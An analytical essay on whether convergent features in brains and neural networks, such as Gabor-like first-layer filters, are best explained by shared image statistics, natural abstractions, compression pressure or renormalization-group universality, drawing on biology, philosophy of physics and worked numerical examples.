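Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have much the same streamlined body, although their ancestors looked very different. All three needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of water allows only a few good shapes for that. To explain a similarity by convergent evolution, one therefore has to show that the animals faced similar pressures and that there were few good solutions.

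Convergence also depends on what the animals inherited, a dependence biologists call contingency. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 forum post that extends the biological idea to learning, notes that the shark's shape requires a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same sea but have very different bodies.

Round receptive fields are not evidence against the influence of image statistics. Lindsey and colleagues' results with narrow layers suggest that oriented filters depend on a layer having plenty of units.

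However, if two systems fail to converge, a researcher can always look for some inherited difference afterwards and blame that. The explanation is testable only if someone names the constraint beforehand, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the optic nerve.

### Convergent and natural abstractions

The 2026 post is about abstractions, meaning summaries that discard detail. An apple has something like 10^25 atomic degrees of freedom, but a few variables such as position and momentum are enough for most purposes. Computation uses energy, so every learner is under pressure to compress. The post predicts that learners with similar data, pressures and aims will often arrive at similar summaries.

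The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the stronger claim that low-dimensional summaries of whatever is relevant far away exist in the world itself, and that many kinds of learner will find them. The standard example is a gas, whose temperature matters at a distance but the positions of its molecules don't. The post accepts that learners converge but attributes this to their shared circumstances, so the convergence could break down under a different architecture, training pressure or optimization method.

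Its best evidence comes from images that fool classifiers. A network and a person may agree on every ordinary photograph of an apple, yet a barely visible change can make the network classify the apple as a toaster. Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To fool these networks, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognize, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by giving it a dark outline and reusing its white areas as snow. So the human-like concept depended on how the network handled scale as well as on the photographs.

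Readers disagreed about whether the post had drawn a real distinction. One commenter wrote that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. If every learner faces them, it's hard to see how an abstraction could be convergent without being natural. This is a good objection to the general contrast, but it doesn't apply to the classifier example, where the networks had the same kind of data and the extra constraint still made a difference.

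In another exchange in the comments, one reader objected that natural clusters require a natural choice of coordinates, because colours that are close together in one colour space may be far apart in another. Someone replied that information theory avoids this choice because the structure it identifies is unchanged by almost any one-to-one transformation of the data. But rotating a set of filters is a one-to-one transformation, so a definition unaffected by such transformations could explain at most why two networks keep the same information, not why their filters are Gabor-like.

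The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns details of the world that stop mattering over distance, as in a gas. The fixed-point explanation requires details of the *learner* to stop mattering. So although the two sound alike, proving that edges are natural abstractions would strengthen the case that V1 and AlexNet resemble each other because they receive similar images.

In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) explicitly reject the view that image statistics, tasks and architecture are enough to explain why brains and networks converge. They argue that the two converge because both must compress their inputs in a changing environment. For example, a network might recognize cows partly by the grass around them, and then need a correction whenever a cow appears on a beach. Suppose this shortcut saves 100 bits at first, but each change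 of setting adds 5 bits of corrections. After more than 20 changes, a representation of the cow itself takes fewer bits overall.

Dittrich and Kinne propose keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying the changes a network experiences, for instance by altering its training images. If the simpler view is right, they say, accuracy on ordinary test images should account for most of a network's similarity to the brain. This test is unfair to the simpler view, because altering the images also alters their statistics. When Asano and colleagues added rescaled copies of a single picture, the first layer improved greatly, as the shared-statistics explanation would predict. Dittrich and Kinne's theory is better seen as a proposal about which pressure the learners share.

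### Do they answer different questions?

Perhaps shared statistics explain why the filters are Gabor-like, while a fixed point explains why they stay that way when the architecture changes. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, draws this kind of distinction for critical phenomena, between explaining why a fluid has a particular set of exponents and explaining why a whole class of systems must share them. One can explain the fluid's exponents by assigning it to its class, without explaining the class itself.

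Franklin illustrates the difference with a traveller who finds that in every house in a foreign country, the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says it makes the child taller, another that it increases intelligence, and a third that it keeps the head cool. Each answer may explain why one household does it, but together they leave it looking like a coincidence that every household does.

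Convergent features could easily be explained separately for each system, with sparse coding for V1, gradient descent for AlexNet and similarity matching for a third system. But all three methods exploit the structure of natural images, so shared data statistics already provide an explanation for why the features are similar.

It also partly explains robustness. An optimum depends only on the objective and the constraints, so anything that appears in neither can't affect it. Fisher's formula has no term for diet, and a sparse-coding objective has no term for whether the learner is made of cells or silicon. Contravariance, the argument that hard tasks have few solutions, also accounts for agreement between networks without using a renormalization-group flow.

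The explanation from shared data statistics still assumes that the learner gets close to the optimum and that it optimizes something like the proposed objective. Nobody knows what V1 optimizes, and AlexNet's training had no term for sparseness. Franklin makes a parallel complaint about RG, that trajectories converging in an abstract space explain nothing until someone connects them to the actual systems. A theory of learning dynamics might explain why learners get close to the optimum, but it would not have to be an RG theory.

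The proposal that universality explains why the filters are robust, while data statistics explain their shape, also misdescribes the physics. In a magnet, the same fixed point explains both why different materials behave alike near the critical point and what that behaviour is. A fixed point that guaranteed robust filters without determining their shape would be unlike the standard examples.

The two explanations would fit together better if image statistics had the role that dimension and symmetry have in a magnet. Fluids and magnets share those features, and RG shows why hardly anything else affects the exponents. An RG theory of learning might show that the phase alignments in natural images are relevant and that the choice of nonlinearity is not. It would then prove that the shared-statistics explanation had picked out the right features, much as Povich recommends. No existing RG theory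 of neural networks does this.

### What a universality class shares

The explanations do compete if the fixed point, rather than the images, is supposed to determine the filters' shape. In that case, what universality explains in physics does not match what V1 and AlexNet have in common.

Xenon reaches its critical point at 17 °C and neon at −229 °C, but in both, the density difference between liquid and vapour vanishes as the same power of the distance from the critical temperature, with an exponent of about 0.33. Magnets with a single preferred axis have the same exponent, as do certain alloys whose two kinds of atom switch between ordered and random arrangements. Batterman cites a stronger claim from Leo Kadanoff that within a class, whole curves have the same form once each variable is multiplied by a suitable constant, however much the atoms and the forces between them differ.

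A first-layer filter is a pattern of weights on individual pixels, which makes it a microscopic detail of the network, closer to the arrangement of atoms in a crystal than to a critical exponent. Universality gives no reason to expect different systems to share such details, and magnets in the same universality class usually don't.

Better candidates for universal quantities would be numbers that don't depend on a filter's size, such as Ringach's σ₁f and σ₂f, the number of stripe cycles within the Gaussian in each direction. Plotting filters this way is a little like E. A. Guggenheim's 1945 graph, in which eight fluids fell on one curve after he divided their temperatures and densities by the critical values. Macaque and cat cells also lie close to a common curve. But Rehn and Sommer got a different range of shapes by defining sparseness differently, so a detail of the learner changed the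 numbers that should have been universal.

Robustness is weaker evidence for an RG flow than it may seem, because an optimum or an average over many random units can be just as robust. Dittrich and Kinne reasonably infer that a shared constraint must have selected the result, since brains and networks have very different histories. But a shared optimum would fit that description as well as an RG fixed point would.

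### What would count as a renormalization-group explanation

Adding random numbers is a simple case in which averaging amounts to an RG flow. Starting with independent draws from a zero-mean distribution, each step adds the numbers in pairs, which is the coarse-graining, and divides each sum by √2, which is the rescaling. The variance stays the same and the excess kurtosis halves. Coin flips scored as +1 and −1 start with an excess kurtosis of −2, and a source that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equals ±√10 starts at 7. After ten steps the values are about −0.002 and 0.007, and both distributions are nearly Gaussian.

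Here we can specify the operation and calculate in advance how fast each difference shrinks. Kurtosis is irrelevant at the Gaussian fixed point, and variance is marginal. A non-zero mean is relevant because it grows by a factor of √2 per step. But this flow destroys the non-Gaussian structure that oriented filters depend on, so it can't explain them.

Averaging blocks of pixels doesn't work either, at least in its simplest form. Consider a Gabor filter whose stripes repeat every 8 pixels. Averaging over 2-by-2 blocks makes them repeat every 4 of the new pixels, and a second step makes them repeat every 2. At the third step each block spans a whole cycle, so the positive and negative stripes cancel. No single filter can therefore be a fixed point of this operation, although a population with filters of every size might be. Until the stripes cancel, σ₁f and σ₂f hardly change, because each step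 halves the widths and doubles the frequency. Filters with different shapes therefore stay different, but explaining convergence requires a step that makes their shapes more similar.

A better coarse-graining would have to act on a space that contains both the network and the cortex. This is hard to do even in physics. Franklin argues that calculations with blocks of spins follow one representative model for each class and never show that a real fluid ends up at the same fixed point. He prefers calculations that start from a smoothed field. Batterman replies that the smoothed field has already lost most of the details, so starting there assumes what needs explaining. For AlexNet and V1, we don't yet have a common description to start from.

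Within artificial networks, however, one could adapt a method of Kadanoff's that Batterman describes. The method uses a parameter λ to turn one system gradually into another, for example by strengthening the interaction between second neighbours in a magnet. In a network, λ might turn one nonlinearity into another or widen the filters. Researchers would train networks at several values of λ, coarse-grain each one repeatedly and measure the distance between their descriptions after every step. Suppose the distance fell from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, halving each time the scale doubled. The change would then be irrelevant, with a scaling exponent of −1, and a proper theory should allow researchers to derive that exponent from the fixed point.

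*There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) holds minimal models to this quantitative standard. It argues that belonging to the right universality class makes them numerically accurate about the transition they describe. A resemblance between diagrams of neural networks and diagrams of block spins falls well short of that standard.

The experiment would need untrained networks as a control, because coarse-graining can make any two networks look alike by reducing both to noise. Oriented filters would have to survive coarse-graining while the differences between networks shrank. The flow should also show which changes matter, such as cutting a layer to a single channel.
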